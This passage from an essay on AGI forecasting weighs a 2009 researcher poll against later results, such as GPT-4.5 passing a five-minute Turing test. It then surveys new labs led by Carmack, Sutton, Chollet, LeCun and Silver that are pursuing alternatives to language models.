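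The poll's dates may prove too late. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported an experiment where judges held five-minute conversations with a person and a machine at once. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a human persona, the judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. A straight line between the poll's 2020 and 2040 answers gives about a 20 per cent chance of a machine passing the test by 2025, so the result would be early but not shocking. It doesn't fully settle the matter, because the pollsters had encouraged people who asked to think of an hour-long test, which chatbots would be less likely to win by tricks.

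The poll was less successful at predicting the method. A strong majority thought that "integrative designs", which combine several approaches as OpenCog did, were more likely than narrow technical ones to contribute critically to human-level AGI. The systems that did best in conversation rely mainly on one method, neural networks trained on text, although their developers now add tools and memory around them.

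The researchers also underestimated the effects of money. When asked to imagine an extra $100 billion of funding (mistyped as $1 billion on some forms), they moved their dates by only a few years. In October 2025 Marcus called the industry's bet on AGI "literally a trillion dollar bet". Nobody can test what would have happened without that spending, but language models depended so much on scale that progress would surely have been much slower.

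Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that the median published forecast had long put human-level AI thirty years away, and that the median researcher in surveys said forty. If people give the same distance whenever they are asked, their answer is closer to a habit than a prediction. The 2009 poll fits this pattern, since its median of 2040 was 31 years away.

Many of the people quoted in this field have since shortened their predictions of when AGI will arrive. Goertzel now says 2029, Karpathy said in 2025 that AGI was about ten years away, and Brockman expects it within a couple of years. These three aren't a survey, and two of them run organisations that sell or promote AI. The shorter predictions could mean that people are finally responding to evidence, or they could reflect a wave of enthusiasm. Hanson pointed out that such waves come every decade or two, always with people saying that this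 time is different. The difference now is that there are working systems to examine, which there weren't when Simon spoke in 1957.

Repeatedly postponing a forecast doesn't show that the event will never happen. Turing's forecast for his five-minute test was due to come true by 2000, and according to Jones and Bergen's result, it came true about 25 years late.

### Starting again on other principles

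Several well-known researchers think language models will be the next disappointment, and some have founded companies to try other approaches. None of the four below had shown a generally capable system by late 2026.

John Carmack, the programmer behind the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, founded Keen Technologies in 2022. In 2023 he told the magazine *Dallas Innovates* that the code for AGI would probably run to tens of thousands of lines, short enough for one person to write. His view is close to Nielsen's hope of a simple algorithm, though he allows for a somewhat longer program. Keen's public work has used video games to study learning, and in 2025 Carmack showed a robot that played Atari games by watching a screen through a camera and moving a joystick.

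Richard Sutton, Keen's most eminent researcher, left in July 2026. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he and his collaborator Khurram Javed left to found Oak Lab. Sutton praised Carmack but said they wanted "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence". He called current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and said it needs fundamentally new ideas. Oak Lab wants to build an agent that keeps learning as it runs and uses about 20 watts, the power of a human brain. A single chip used to train language models can draw 700 watts. The 20-watt target is a good test of efficiency, but a lab could build a general system long before meeting it.

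François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, started Ndea with Mike Knoop in 2025. Chollet thinks deep learning needs too many examples and adapts badly to anything new. Ndea wants to combine it with program synthesis, an automatic search for a program that fits a few examples. A neural network would suggest which programs to try, so the search wouldn't have to run them all the way the bounded version of AIXI does.

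Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, reports Chollet's charge that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the industry into language models. But the best-known results on ARC Prize's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, have come from language models, which is awkward for him. He can reply that these models need an enormous amount of training to get those results, and that his complaint was always about how efficiently a system learns.

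**AMI Labs.** Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in November 2025 after twelve years. His reason, quoted in IO+'s *Europe's $1B AI bet* (2026), was that language models "can't truly reason or plan, because they lack a model of the world". In July 2026, Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* reported that he was still calling them a dead end.

AMI builds on a design called JEPA, which LeCun proposed in 2022. A network turns a scene into a list of numbers, then predicts the list for a later or hidden part of the scene instead of predicting every pixel. A self-driving car, for example, has to predict where a bouncing ball will go but can ignore its texture. Training has to stop the network from giving every scene the same list, because its predictions would then always be right but would contain no information about the scene. The network thus learns which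 details matter and which it can leave out, the question that troubled Hanson and Lee.

AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it had about a dozen researchers. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that the company had neither a product nor a research result of its own, though LeCun and some of his new colleagues had published a model called VL-JEPA in December. The 1.6-billion-parameter model reportedly matched 2-billion-parameter models at understanding images, while doing about a third as much work to turn its predictions into text. In Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, chief executive Alexandre LeBrun said AMI wasn't the kind of start-up that could release a product in three months, because it "starts with fundamental research".

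**Ineffable Intelligence.** David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, left the lab in January 2026 to run this London company. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he considers language models limited because they are built on human knowledge. In 2025 he and Sutton had called for systems that learn continually from their own experience over months or years. Silver wants a system that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", whereas Cyc relied on people to enter its knowledge by hand.

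Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). By September it had added six "cofounders" (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*), three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game *StarCraft II*.

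AlphaGo Zero gives Silver better evidence for his approach than most people on the 2020 list had for theirs. But Go has exact rules, so a program can simulate it perfectly with very little computation. *StarCraft II* is messier, and AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games before it improved by playing against copies of itself. Most of the world has no simulator that is both fast and accurate. Ineffable will have to build one, along with a way to score the results, or find a way for its system to learn without them.
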